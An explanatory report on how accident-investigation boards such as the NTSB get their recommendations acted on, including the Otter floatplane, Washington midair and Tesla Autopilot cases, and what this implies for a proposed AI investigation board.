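# What happens to accident investigators' recommendations when no regulator can enforce them, and who would act on those of an AI board

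## What an investigation board can and cannot do

An investigation board establishes why an accident happened and recommends changes, but it cannot punish anyone or order anyone to act. The best-known example is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents to aircraft, trains, ships, pipelines and road vehicles. The United States also has the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) for chemical plants, and Britain has the Air Accidents Investigation Branch. These boards produce an account of the accident and recommendations, which are written requests that a named party make a specific change. That party, called the addressee, can be an agency, a company or an association. The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*.

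No one has to follow the board's recommendations. In US transport, though, there is often a sector regulator, an agency with legal power to set and enforce safety rules for one industry, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for flying or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for cars. If the regulator agrees with the investigators, it can turn their recommendation into a rule that the whole industry must follow. The United States has no dedicated regulator of this kind for AI, so anyone who proposes an AI investigation board has to explain who would act on its findings.

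### Why investigators do not enforce

People talk more freely to an investigator who cannot prosecute them, fine them or take away their license. The English High Court relied on this after a Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a main road during the Shoreham air show in August 2015, killing eleven people. The pilot survived, and Sussex Police asked the court for the statements he had made to the accident investigators. In *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor*, Singh (2016) refused, finding it "almost inconceivable" that a court could properly order such a disclosure. Disclosure would have a "chilling effect" on future witnesses, and it would also be unfair, because the investigators can compel answers and have no clear practice of cautioning the people they interview. The police could question the pilot themselves, and apparently had.

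The protection has limits. Singh released film from cockpit cameras, which were there for private and commercial reasons, and doubted that the order would deter other pilots from carrying them. The chilling effect also rests more on common sense than on measurement. The same judgment cites a 2010 Canadian appeal over a cockpit voice recording, in which the court noted that nobody had produced evidence of such an effect. US rules are still written as if the argument were settled. Under the federal regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, an NTSB investigation has no adverse parties and does not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame.

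A second reason for keeping the two jobs apart is that a weak safety rule, or a good one that nobody enforced, may contribute to an accident, and the agency responsible for the rule is badly placed to find this out. Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's chairman, argued in *The NTSB* (2017), an article for the international pilots' federation IFALPA, that an agency in that position often "neglects or minimizes" its own mistakes. Hart added that many NTSB investigations produce more recommendations to the regulator than to anyone else.

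Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also houses the FAA, and moved it out in 1974. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes Congress's reasoning that no agency could do investigative work unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, which covers transportation, allows the Secretary of Transportation to take part in an aircraft investigation but not in establishing the probable cause. Other agencies keep their own powers to investigate the same accident, and the FBI takes priority if the Attorney General concludes that the cause may have been a deliberate crime.

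The arrangement has an obvious cost: the people who know most about an accident cannot order the repair.

### One recommendation, from finding to closure

On September 4, 2022, a De Havilland Canada DHC-3 Otter, a floatplane designed in the early 1950s, dived almost vertically into Mutiny Bay in Washington State. The pilot and all nine passengers died. Salvage crews finished raising the wreckage on September 30, and investigators had a finding less than three weeks later.

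A single actuator holds the Otter's horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail) at its angle. A clamp nut joins the top of the actuator to its barrel, and a ring of bent wire stops the nut from unscrewing. In the wreckage, the nut had unscrewed, its threads showed no sign of tearing, and the ring was missing. The investigators did not yet know whether the ring had been in place before the crash, but they decided they knew enough, because any other Otter without a properly fitted ring could lose control in the same way.

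The investigators next had to decide where to send their recommendation. According to the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, the guide to the board's public database, a recommendation goes to whoever is best able to act on the problem, public or private. The natural candidate was Viking Air, the Canadian company that held the design approval. But on October 26 Viking published a letter advising operators to check the ring. The board thought this check should deal with the hazard if operators made it, but the letter was only advisory, as the investigators explained in the NTSB's *Require Immediate One-Time Inspection of De Havilland Canada DHC-3 Horizontal Stabilizer Actuator* (2022). The FAA could compel American operators to make the check, and Transport Canada, the regulator in the aircraft's home country, could compel Canadian ones. The board wrote to both regulators the same day.

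In a single sentence, recommendation A-22-23, the board asked the FAA to require all operators of the type to inspect the lock ring once, immediately, using the method in Viking's letter, and to report what they found. The request was deliberately narrow. If the board had asked for "better oversight of maintenance", it could have spent years arguing with the FAA over whether the FAA had complied.

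Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, said she wanted every Otter grounded until its operator had inspected it. But the NTSB has no authority to ground aircraft, and the FAA, which does, had not yet grounded the Otters, according to Alaska Public Media's *NTSB asks operators to inspect Alaska's popular Otter bush planes* (2022).

On October 28, two days after the request, the FAA signed an airworthiness directive, a binding order to everyone who operates a type of aircraft. *Airworthiness Directives; Viking Air Limited* (2022) took effect on November 2 and gave operators ten flying hours to make the inspection. They had to repair a missing or badly fitted ring before the next flight, and send the FAA their results. The agency skipped the usual public comment because of the danger. It estimated that each of 63 aircraft would need one hour's labor for the inspection, at $85, and another $85 for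 the reporting.

The board then gave the reply a status grade, which is its published judgment. On February 22, 2023, it marked A-22-23 "Closed—Acceptable Action". The NTSB follows each recommendation until it closes, which usually takes several years, but this one had been open for less than four months.

The FAA's order is a plain case of uptake, meaning that the addressee has made the recommended change or an equivalent one, not just promised to. But closure shows only that the addressee did its part. By August 2023, six months after the board closed the file, the FAA could confirm inspections on only 16 of the 67 Otters on the US register, according to the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Aviation Investigation Report AIR-23-01*. Some of the rest may not have flown ten hours, and some operators may not have sent in the form.

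Transport Canada received an almost identically worded recommendation but took a weaker step, sending owners a safety alert that recommended the inspection without requiring it. The board graded this "Open—Acceptable Alternate Response" and waited for proof that every Canadian Otter had been inspected. By February 2023, the owners of about 82% of the Canadian fleet had either done the inspection or planned to. The Canadian figure includes planned inspections while the American one counts only finished ones, so the comparison does not show that advice worked better than an order. Canada made inspections mandatory in December 2024.

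In its final report the board also asked for a backup fastening on the nut. The FAA acted much more slowly on this than it had on an $85 inspection. In June 2025, 21 months after the request, it proposed requiring the fastening, at an estimated $2,240 per aircraft (*Airworthiness Directives; Viking Air Limited*, 2025). It has since issued a final rule that replaces the 2022 order. The board also wanted criteria by which mechanics could judge whether a used lock ring was still fit. The manufacturer instead rewrote its manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics take the actuator apart. The NTSB was satisfied with this change and closed the recommendation in April 2026.

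The NTSB has more than a dozen status grades. The ones a reader is most likely to meet are these:

| Status grade | Meaning | Uptake? |
|---|---|---|
| Open—Await Response | The board has sent the recommendation and has no reply yet | No |
| Open—Acceptable Response | The addressee plans to do what the board asked | Not yet |
| Open—Acceptable Alternate Response | The addressee plans something else that would meet the same aim | Not yet |
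| Open—Unacceptable Response | The addressee disagrees or is too slow, and the board is still pressing | No |
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The addressee has done what the board asked | Yes |
| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | The addressee has met the aim by other means | Yes |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The addressee refuses and the board sees no point in further argument | No |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The addressee never replied | No |
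| Closed—Reconsidered | The board accepts the addressee's objection, or finds that it chose an addressee who could not act | No |

In this table, "acceptable" can describe a plan as well as finished work, so the acceptance rate (the share of graded recommendations that the board rates acceptable) can include promised action. Boards also differ in how they treat recipients who don't reply. The CSB counts the lack of a reply as an unacceptable response after 270 days.

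### Who has to answer

A duty to reply is a legal obligation to answer a recommendation by a deadline, but not to follow it. Section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. The Secretary can agree to adopt all of it, agree to adopt part of it, or refuse, and must give a timetable for whatever will be adopted and reasons for whatever is refused. The board then publishes the recommendation and the response. The Secretary also reports to Congress every year on recommendations about airlines, listing unfinished work and recent refusals and explaining any deadline the department has missed.

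The rule covers the board's recommendations to the FAA and NHTSA because both belong to the Secretary's department. It also covers the department's pipeline and hazardous-materials agency, PHMSA, which acknowledges the obligation in its *Aviation Recommendations*. Section 1135 allows the Secretary to refuse every recommendation, as long as the reasons arrive within 90 days.

Outside the Department of Transportation, only the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, has a similar duty to reply. Since December 2022, section 721 of the U.S. Code's *Title 14* has given its Commandant 90 days to tell the NTSB whether the service agrees with a recommendation. If no answer comes, the board must notify two committees of Congress. Neither this section nor the one covering the Department of Transportation places any duty on manufacturers, airlines, trade associations or state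 governments, so the board can only ask them to reply. The NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* begins its advice with "Please respond" and requests an answer within 90 days, or 30 for urgent matters.

### Four situations

A duty to reply means the board hears back, but whether anything changes depends more on who has the power to order the change. There are four situations to distinguish.

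In the Otter case a regulator could order the inspection, and did.

A regulator can also have the power to act and not use it. The NTSB has long pressed the Coast Guard to require safety management systems, which are a company's organized procedures for finding and controlling risks, on passenger vessels. Homendy was still pressing in September 2024, five years after a fire on the dive boat *Conception* killed 34 people (The Maritime Executive, *NTSB Greater Speed Needed as USCG Still Delays on Small Boat Safety*, 2024). In the NTSB's *Letter to Sec Mayorkas and Adm Fagan*, Homendy complained of "unacceptable inaction" to the head of the Coast Guard and the cabinet secretary who oversees it. When an agency is the obstacle, it is at least the right body to press.

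Elsewhere, investigators know what should change and which company could change it, but no regulator can compel that company to act. Without the FAA and Transport Canada, any change in the Otter case would have depended on Viking's letter and the operators' willingness to act on it.

Finally, a recommendation may have no obvious addressee. Suppose nobody held the Otter's design approval, nobody kept a register of the aircraft, and every owner had built the tail differently. The finding about the lock ring could still be correct, but the board would have no one to write to who could fix more than one airplane.

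Often no regulator has the power to act on findings about AI, and for some findings there is no one to send them to. No US agency can do to an AI model what the FAA did to the Otter. NHTSA has powers over cars and the FAA over aircraft, including the software in them, but neither has such powers over a general-purpose model that writes code or runs errands on the internet. A board may then be able to address its recommendations only to a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), which is free to decline them. Causes also tend to be spread across several parties. One company trains the model, another builds it into a product, a third connects the product to its own files, and an employee there types the instruction that ends in harm. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, copies may be running on machines that aren't listed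 on any register. And if the fault lies in a testing method that all the developers share, no association has the authority to change it for all of them. These difficulties arose in practice in 2026, when an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led to an investigation of OpenAI's agents.

Without an order from a regulator, a board has to rely on other kinds of pressure. It can track each recommendation by keeping it open, publishing its grade and continuing to ask. A duty to reply makes the addressee take a position on the record. Public naming exposes an addressee that refuses or stalls, as Homendy's letter did with the Coast Guard. An industry code is a technical standard written by a private association. It binds only if a law, contract or insurer requires it, but a change to the code can reach firms that the board has never heard of. Lawsuits can make it expensive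 to have ignored a known hazard, though the NTSB points out that a US statute keeps the board's own accident reports out of evidence in suits for damages. Large customers, especially governments, can refuse to buy until the supplier has made the change. Legislation can impose the change directly or give an agency the power to impose it.

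## The NTSB, the FAA and NHTSA: what an acceptance rate measures

Of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed, 82% ended with the recommended change in place, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. That is a strong record for a body that cannot give orders, and supporters of an AI investigation board have good reason to cite it. But many of those recommendations went to the FAA, NHTSA and other agencies that can write binding rules, so 82% is closer to an upper limit for an AI board than to a forecast. The percentage also depends a good deal on how the NTSB counts.

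### Rebuilding the rate by hand

In January 2009 the NTSB published an acceptance rate for each federal transport agency it writes to, together with the number of recommendations in every status grade. The figures are far too old to describe the agencies today, but they are detailed enough for anyone to rebuild the rates. This formula reproduces them to the second decimal place:

> acceptance rate = (closed acceptable + open acceptable) ÷ (closed acceptable + open acceptable + closed unacceptable + open unacceptable)

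By January 2009 the FAA had received 4,429 recommendations. The board had closed 3,090 of them as acceptable: the FAA had done what the board asked in 2,556, met the aim by other means in 525, and done more than the board asked in 9 ("Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action"). Another 264 were still open, but the FAA had a plan that the board found acceptable. The board had closed 659 as unacceptable and was still disputing 94 with the FAA. The acceptance rate is the first two groups (3,354) divided by all four (4,107), or 81.67%.

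The calculation excludes the remaining 322 recommendations. The FAA had not yet answered 81 of them. The board had withdrawn 148 after reconsidering them, decided that 44 no longer applied, and graded 49 "superseded" because newer recommendations had replaced them.

So the formula counts a promise as a success and ignores some recommendations that never led to anything. A stricter measure is the share of all the recommendations issued that the board has closed as acceptable. The two can be far apart:

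| Agency, January 2009 | Done | Promised | Unacceptable, open or closed | Left out of the rate | All issued | Acceptance rate | Done, as a share of all issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 3,090 | 264 | 753 | 322 | 4,429 | 81.67% | 70% |
| NHTSA | 209 | 45 | 31 | 50 | 335 | 89.12% | 62% |
| FMCSA (trucks and buses) | 25 | 24 | 18 | 3 | 70 | 73.13% | 36% |
| PHMSA (pipelines, hazardous materials) | 12 | 23 | 3 | 3 | 41 | 92.11% | 29% |
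| Coast Guard | 793 | 22 | 308 | 114 | 1,237 | 72.57% | 64% |

NHTSA has a much higher acceptance rate than the FAA but has carried out a smaller share of the recommendations it received. PHMSA has the highest acceptance rate in the table and the smallest share carried out. It was less than four years old at the time and had inherited 25 open recommendations from its predecessor, so it had had little time to carry out the many it had accepted.

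The stricter share has the opposite fault, because it counts a recommendation that the board issued last month as a failure. This lowers the rates of young agencies such as PHMSA and FMCSA, which dates from 2000. Of the 29 recommendations to FMCSA that the board had closed as either acceptable or unacceptable, 25 (86%) were closed as acceptable. FMCSA's rate on the same day is therefore 36%, 73% or 86%, depending on how it is calculated. An agency can keep the last of these rates high by leaving difficult recommendations open for years.

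The acceptance rate for all recipients together stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% in every year from 1988 to 2008, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information*. One would expect the rate to be this steady if each year's figure covers everything since 1967. The FAA's total already included 4,107 graded recommendations, so 100 new refusals in a single year would have lowered its rate only from 81.7% to 79.7%. An agency's conduct could get much worse for several years before the change was clear from a cumulative rate.

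### The backlog at the end of 2025

In 2025 the NTSB issued 131 new recommendations. Its published figures for how many it closed that year differ. The website figures, updated in August 2026, show 67 closed as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, while the annual report shows 113 and 12. Both sources describe counting a recommendation to several recipients once for each recipient who closes it, so the counting rule does not explain the gap. The gap is widest for urgent recommendations, with 3 closures on the website and 16 in the annual report, which would be consistent with the website in practice ignoring the number of recipients. By either count, close to nine in ten of the recommendations that the NTSB closed as acceptable or unacceptable in 2025 were acceptable.

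The figures for individual agencies are less flattering. The annual report lists what each agency finished in 2025 and how many of its open recommendations carried an unacceptable grade at the end of the year:

| Agency, 2025 | Closed acceptable | Closed unacceptable | Open, unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| NHTSA | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| FMCSA | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
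| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| All Department of Transportation agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

NHTSA closed five recommendations that year, all acceptably, for a 100% acceptance rate on the year's closures. It also had 62 open recommendations on which the NTSB considered its response unacceptable, up from none in January 2009. If nothing else had changed since then, those 62 would have lowered its acceptance rate from 89% to 73%. Its actual rate also depends on what else NHTSA has completed or refused since 2009. NHTSA once looked like the most cooperative large recipient of NTSB recommendations, but it now has the longest list of disputes.

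Highway safety also accounts for the largest share of the board's open recommendations. Of the 1,143 open on September 30, 2025, 454 concerned roads and 300 concerned aviation, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The request also shows that, in the fiscal year that ended that day, federal agencies received 56 of the 138 new recommendations (41%) and accounted for 44 of the 79 that the board closed as acceptable (56%). Private companies received 39 of the new recommendations (28%) and accounted for 10 of those closed as acceptable (13%). Companies may therefore be slower or less willing to act than agencies, but the evidence is weak. Most of the recommendations that the board closed that year were several years old, and the mix of recipients may have been different when it issued them.

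### What a grade leaves out

An acceptance rate counts every recommendation equally, whether the board asked for a bulletin or for a rule that makes every airline refit its fleet. In October 2021, crude oil leaked into San Pedro Bay, California, from an underwater pipeline that ships' anchors had struck months earlier. The board asked PHMSA to publish a bulletin encouraging pipeline companies to adopt safety management systems, and PHMSA did so in March 2025. This counts as uptake because the board had asked only for a bulletin, but no pipeline company has to do anything as a result.

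The "superseded" grade can hide a long wait. In 2018 the board asked the FAA for cockpit voice recorders that keep much more audio, because existing ones kept recording over the evidence. One incident behind the request occurred in July 2017, when an Airbus at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and descended to about 100 feet above four waiting airliners before climbing away. According to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*, the board replaced one of the 2018 recommendations with a new one in 2024, after an investigation at Kennedy Airport in New York. If the board marks an old request simply as superseded, that request drops out of the acceptance rate, and the new one starts with no refusals against it. The board has a separate grade, "Closed—Unacceptable Action/Superseded", for when it also wants to record that the addressee fell short.

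Acceptance rates leave out improvements that follow an investigation without a formal recommendation. The board calls these safety actions, and it counted 356 of them in 2025, nearly three for every recommendation it issued. After a streetcar derailed in Somerville, Massachusetts, investigators could not tell why the operator had run a double red signal, because the car had no cameras. They pressed the Boston transit authority about this, and it began fitting cameras to all its streetcars in April 2025. After two gas explosions in Jackson, Mississippi, the gas company Atmos Energy found 2,206 underground leaks within the city limits and reported that it had repaired them all. But the board's definition also includes changes that companies begin independently of its investigation, so not all 356 can be attributed to the investigators' influence.

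### Why journalists found a worse record

*Up in the Air* (Featherston, Sterman and colleagues), an investigation by the television news unit InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism at Indiana University, reviewed the NTSB's aviation recommendations since 2000. Of the 1,752 recommendations, 1,396 went to the FAA. Nearly a quarter of those ended in refusal or were replaced by a new one after another crash. Of the 187 still open, about one in three had an unacceptable response, and 15 had been open for more than ten years.

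This looks much worse than an acceptance rate of 82%, partly because the methods differ. The journalists counted failures and included superseded recommendations, which the NTSB's formula leaves out. Their count also began in 2000, so it excluded the changes the FAA made in the board's first three decades.

The method does not explain all of the difference. In the January 2009 figures, which go back to the board's beginnings, 708 of 4,429 recommendations, or 16%, were refused or superseded. On a similar count, the FAA's record since 2000 is worse than its record up to 2009. Only 49 of the 708 were superseded. Either the FAA has refused more often since, or the board has more often replaced an old request with a new one. The journalists' percentage combines the two, so it doesn't show which happened.

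Their examples also show that the board can grade a response unacceptable even when the regulator has done much of what it asked. In 2006 a Comair jet in Lexington, Kentucky, took off from the wrong runway, which was too short for it, and 49 people died. The board made eleven recommendations to the FAA, which carried out most of them. Two were graded unacceptable because the FAA had imposed the changes on airlines, which carry most passengers, but not on other operators that carry people for hire.

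A recommendation from 2016 has had less success. After a fatal crash in Akron, Ohio, the board asked the FAA to require charter and commuter operators to install flight data recorders and run a program to monitor the data. It has repeated the request five times. At least 19 people have died in later accidents that led the board to raise it again. Nine of them, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant and his daughter, died in a helicopter crash in 2020.

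The FAA's usual objection is cost. The NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would prevent an accident, but Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, told the journalists that his agency has to justify its rules to the White House budget office with a cost-benefit analysis. In the correspondence on responses that the NTSB had graded unacceptable, Featherston and colleagues found the word "cost" in 90 cases and cost-benefit analysis in at least 29. An unacceptable grade therefore doesn't prove negligence, because the regulator may have weighed the same facts under a different legal test and decided against the change.

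### Counting after four years

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has no more power to compel them than the NTSB has. But GAO measures its success over a fixed period, as the share of its recommendations that agencies have implemented four years after it made them. In recent years that share has been roughly three in four.

A fixed deadline solves several of the problems with the acceptance rate. A promise counts only if the agency has kept it by the fourth year. New and old agencies get the same amount of time, and leaving a recommendation open can't improve the score. Each year's result also covers one year's recommendations instead of half a century's, so recent events affect it more. Under this measure, the board's 2018 request for longer cockpit recordings would have counted only if it had produced results by 2022.

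The drawback is that some safety changes take longer than four years for good reasons, such as the time needed to design equipment and install it in thousands of aircraft. GAO's percentage also can't be compared directly with the NTSB's to judge which body is more persuasive, because auditors often ask an agency to improve its own procedures, which may cost it little, while accident investigators may ask it to require expensive equipment that the industry will resist. GAO and the NTSB also each decide whether their own recommendations have been carried out.

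### The Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Few accidents have brought the NTSB so much public attention, and the regulator that received its recommendations, the FAA, had all the powers it needed to act on them.

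Investigators saw early on that a helicopter route passed too close beneath the landing path to one of the runways, with a vertical gap of 75 feet where the two overlapped. On March 7, 2025, the NTSB made two urgent recommendations to the FAA. According to the FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*, the agency had already restricted helicopters over that stretch of river in January, and it added further procedures in March. The NTSB agrees that the Secretary of Transportation acted immediately.

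The full investigation took a year. The NTSB listed the FAA's failures first in its finding of probable cause. It found that the agency had placed the helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not reviewed its routes regularly, and had not acted on earlier recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision there. In January 2026 the board issued 50 recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and 8 to the Army.

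The NTSB (2026) sent its formal letter to the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, on February 17. The replies appeared on the board's website on May 18, the last day of the 90-day period. An FAA spokesperson told The Air Current, an aviation news service, that the agency had fully dealt with seven of the recommendations and would finish more than half by the end of 2027. The FAA wrote that it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" many of the others, without saying whether or when it would do what the board had asked. It promised an update on all the recommendations by the end of May 2027. The Army agreed with seven of the eight recommendations it received, or at least with their intent.

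The most contested recommendation concerned ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their position by radio. Most aircraft near busy airports already have to carry the transmitting half, ADS-B Out. The receiving half, ADS-B In, shows pilots the traffic around them and can warn them aloud, but no rule requires it. The board simulated the collision with ADS-B In installed and found that the jet's crew would have heard warnings 59 and 35 seconds before impact. According to Homendy, the helicopter crew would have had 48 seconds' warning.

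The NTSB had been asking for ADS-B In since February 2008. It asked again in 2021, after two sightseeing planes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska. The FAA agreed that the technology was useful but preferred to encourage operators to install it voluntarily, because a rule could "take several years". When the board objected, the agency took almost a year and a half to answer that its existing requirements were adequate. It repeated that position in 2024, the year before the Washington collision. The FAA had complied with its duty to reply, and the board had published the refusals, but neither step had led to a requirement.

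In its May 2026 reply, the FAA said it would "initiate rulemaking" on equipment, but that legislation in Congress could affect the timing and the approach. The board wanted the FAA to commit to requiring ADS-B In and found no such commitment in the reply. In July, Bedford told Reuters that the FAA could go ahead without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers, so the pending legislation had given the agency a reason to wait.

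In a statement on July 27, six months after the recommendations, Homendy said the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps, and the NTSB urged Congress to settle on a final bill. In September the board published its grades for the FAA's 33 responses, rating 11 unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*, Reuters).

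If the board had accepted all of the other 22 responses, the FAA's acceptance rate for the collision would have been 67%. By the FAA's own count in May, it had finished seven of the 33 recommendations, or 21%.

The FAA moved fastest on matters that it runs itself. It closed the helicopter route, stopped controllers in most controlled airspace from letting helicopter and airplane pilots keep apart by eye, and audited its helicopter charts in several regions. It was much slower where a recommendation would make aircraft owners buy equipment, such as ADS-B In. For a newer generation of collision-avoidance system, it agreed to update the standards but did not commit to requiring the system. The agency also delayed on one matter within its own control, putting off until 2027 any decision on how many flights per hour the airport should accept. Still, the pattern resembles the Otter case, in which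 an $85 inspection took two days to order and a $2,240 modification took years.

### Congress as enforcer

Unlike the NTSB, Congress can order the FAA to write a rule. In this case it took up the board's recommendations unusually quickly, then spent most of a year disagreeing about them.

The Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which centered on ADS-B, without opposition in December 2025. In the House, the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed under a fast-track procedure. House leaders had their own bill, the ALERT Act. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) published a letter from all four of its members saying they could not support that bill as introduced, mainly because it would not require ADS-B In wherever aircraft must carry ADS-B Out. The NTSB also released a side-by-side comparison of the bill and the board's recommendations. The version the House passed in April, by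 396 votes to 10, was an attempt to address all 50 recommendations.

The board's objections were probably one reason for the change, but relatives of the victims had made repeated trips to the Capitol, and the pilots' union was campaigning too. The NTSB could supply a detailed list of recommendations against which anyone could check a draft law. If a member of Congress claimed that a bill carried out the recommendations when it did not, investigators would contradict the claim in public.

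The two chambers then had to reconcile their bills. On November 17 the committee leaders agreed on the provisions for civil aviation but were still negotiating over military aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). Military aircraft mattered because the Black Hawk had not been broadcasting its position. The Army had left ADS-B Out switched off for security reasons, although this was a training flight. Investigators found that the unit would not have worked even if it had been on.

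On December 7, 2026, the negotiators announced a complete agreement under the ROTOR Act's name. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it sets a 2031 deadline for ADS-B In. The agreement also excludes routine and proficiency flights from the exemption that had let military aircraft fly near busy airports without transmitting, and gives the FAA one year to change its regulations to match. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) lists several checks on whether the agencies comply, including a GAO report comparing use of the exemption before and after the change.

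As of that day, neither chamber had voted on the final text. Lawmakers expected to attach it to a year-end package, most likely a government funding bill, according to the Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). If it passes and the FAA meets the deadline, the requirement will come 23 years after the NTSB first called for it.

The wait was longer for positive train control, a system that brakes a train automatically if the driver misses a signal, goes too fast or enters a stretch of track that workers are using. The NTSB first recommended automatic control of this kind in 1970, after two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. The board could send its recommendations to a regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, but for decades the agency did not require the system across the network. Railroads objected to the cost, and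 the technology was immature for much of that time.

In September 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The following month Congress passed a law requiring positive train control on main lines that carry passengers or certain hazardous materials, with a deadline at the end of 2015. Most railroads were going to miss it, so Congress extended the deadline, in some cases to the end of 2020. The railroads finished in the last days of that year.

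The recommendation took 38 years to become law, and the railroads took another 12 to comply. GAO's four-year measure would have counted it as a failure, although the NTSB's eventually counted it as a success. The board's persistence mattered because, when Congress was ready to act after Chatsworth, the board had already identified what would have prevented the collision. But nearly four decades of requests did not produce a law until there was a disaster close to a major city.

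### The Most Wanted List

From 1990 to 2023, the NTSB kept pressing such requests mainly through its Most Wanted List, a short public list of the safety improvements it considered most important. When the board announced the end of the list, Homendy said it had been useful "especially in the days before social media" (NTSB, 2023). She argued that without it the board could respond more quickly to new problems and choose more freely which recommendations to promote.

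The board credits the list with some large changes. Metro Magazine's *NTSB Retires Most Wanted List of Transportation Safety Improvements* lists positive train control first. The NTSB's own page about the list adds limits on airline pilots' working hours to reduce fatigue, tougher standards for flying in icy conditions, and systems that keep fuel tanks from exploding. The board had asked for all of these changes and all of them happened, but it is harder to say whether the list caused them. The board chose the subjects because they were important, and important subjects also attract the attention of grieving families, journalists and members of Congress. A fair test would compare them with similarly important recommendations that never made the list, which the board's account does not do.

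In 2003, the NTSB itself questioned how effective its advocacy was and ordered a 30-day review at the end of a meeting to update the list. The acceptance rate could not have helped much, because it was calculated from totals going back to 1967 and would have barely moved even if every item on the list had succeeded. The rate for all recipients was 81.2% in 1990, when the list began, and 81.9% in 2003.

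## The NTSB's recommendations to Tesla and to 30 bridge owners

Most of the recommendations described so far went to federal agencies that have to reply and can often write rules. The NTSB also writes directly to companies, states and local authorities, which don't have to reply. Tesla had not formally replied about four years after a 2017 request, but when the board wrote to 30 bridge owners in March 2025, it had replies covering all of them within eight months.

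### Six carmakers, five replies

The NTSB's 2017 recommendations to Tesla and five other carmakers concerned partial automation, meaning systems that steer, brake and accelerate a car while the driver stays responsible and keeps watching the road. People are bad at watching a machine that works well most of the time, because their attention drifts. The NTSB asked the carmakers to add safeguards that would stop drivers from using the systems in conditions they were not designed for, such as on the wrong kind of road (H-17-41), and to monitor effectively whether the driver was paying attention (H-17-42). Most systems checked only how the driver handled the steering wheel, a method that the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* calls inadequate.

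The other five carmakers replied. By February 2020 Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW had told the board how their systems kept drivers engaged, and the board had accepted their answers, according to Claims Journal (2020). These replies may have required little work, since a carmaker that already had a suitable safeguard only needed to describe it. The board's acceptance therefore does not show that any of them changed a car because of the recommendation.

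Tesla had sent nothing to the officials who follow up the board's recommendations. "It's not the norm," said Chris O'Neil, an NTSB spokesman, adding that most recipients answer within the 90 days the board allows. That same month the NTSB repeated both recommendations to Tesla after another investigation.

In October 2021 Homendy complained again, in a letter to Tesla that the board made public. Homendy wrote that the other five carmakers had described what they would do, but Tesla had not officially responded (Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*). By then Tesla was testing newer driver-assistance software on public roads. Homendy objected that it was doing so "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" that had allowed three fatal crashes.

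In the same month, Tesla did answer a different agency, NHTSA, which had requested information for its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla sent a partial response by NHTSA's deadline and asked the agency to keep it secret, according to PBS News' *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*. The NTSB, by contrast, publishes its correspondence about recommendations, and it warned recipients in 2025 that it would treat a reply marked confidential as "nonresponsive" (NTSB (2025)). If the same rule applied in 2017, a company worried about lawsuits had a reason to stay silent, although the other five carmakers replied anyway.

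During those years Tesla did adjust the sensors meant to detect hands on the steering wheel, and in 2021 it began using cameras inside the car to check whether drivers were paying attention, according to BloombergQuint's *Tesla criticized for not responding to accident investigators*. The NTSB had suggested in 2017 that such cameras could work well. These changes went some way toward meeting H-17-42, though Tesla never acknowledged it. Tesla may have had other reasons for the changes, since some of its competitors already used such cameras.

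Both recommendations, H-17-41 and H-17-42, still appear to be open. In August 2026, the NTSB's list of its recommendations on automation gave no closing date for either, but gave September 2024 for a related recommendation, H-17-43. The list does not grade each carmaker separately, so it does not show which companies have satisfied the board.

### The recall

The NTSB had also tried to reach carmakers through their regulator, NHTSA. In 2017 it asked NHTSA, in recommendation H-17-38, to verify that manufacturers had installed the safeguards described in H-17-41. NHTSA (2018) stressed the need to teach drivers what the systems could and could not do. It said it planned "no further action" and asked the NTSB to close the recommendation as acceptable.

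In 2020 the board tried again with more specific requests. It asked NHTSA to evaluate Teslas with Autopilot for safety defects (H-20-2), and to develop a performance standard for driver monitoring and require such monitoring (H-20-3 and H-20-4). The following year the NTSB (2021) attached a list of its open recommendations on automated vehicles to its comments on a rule NHTSA was considering.

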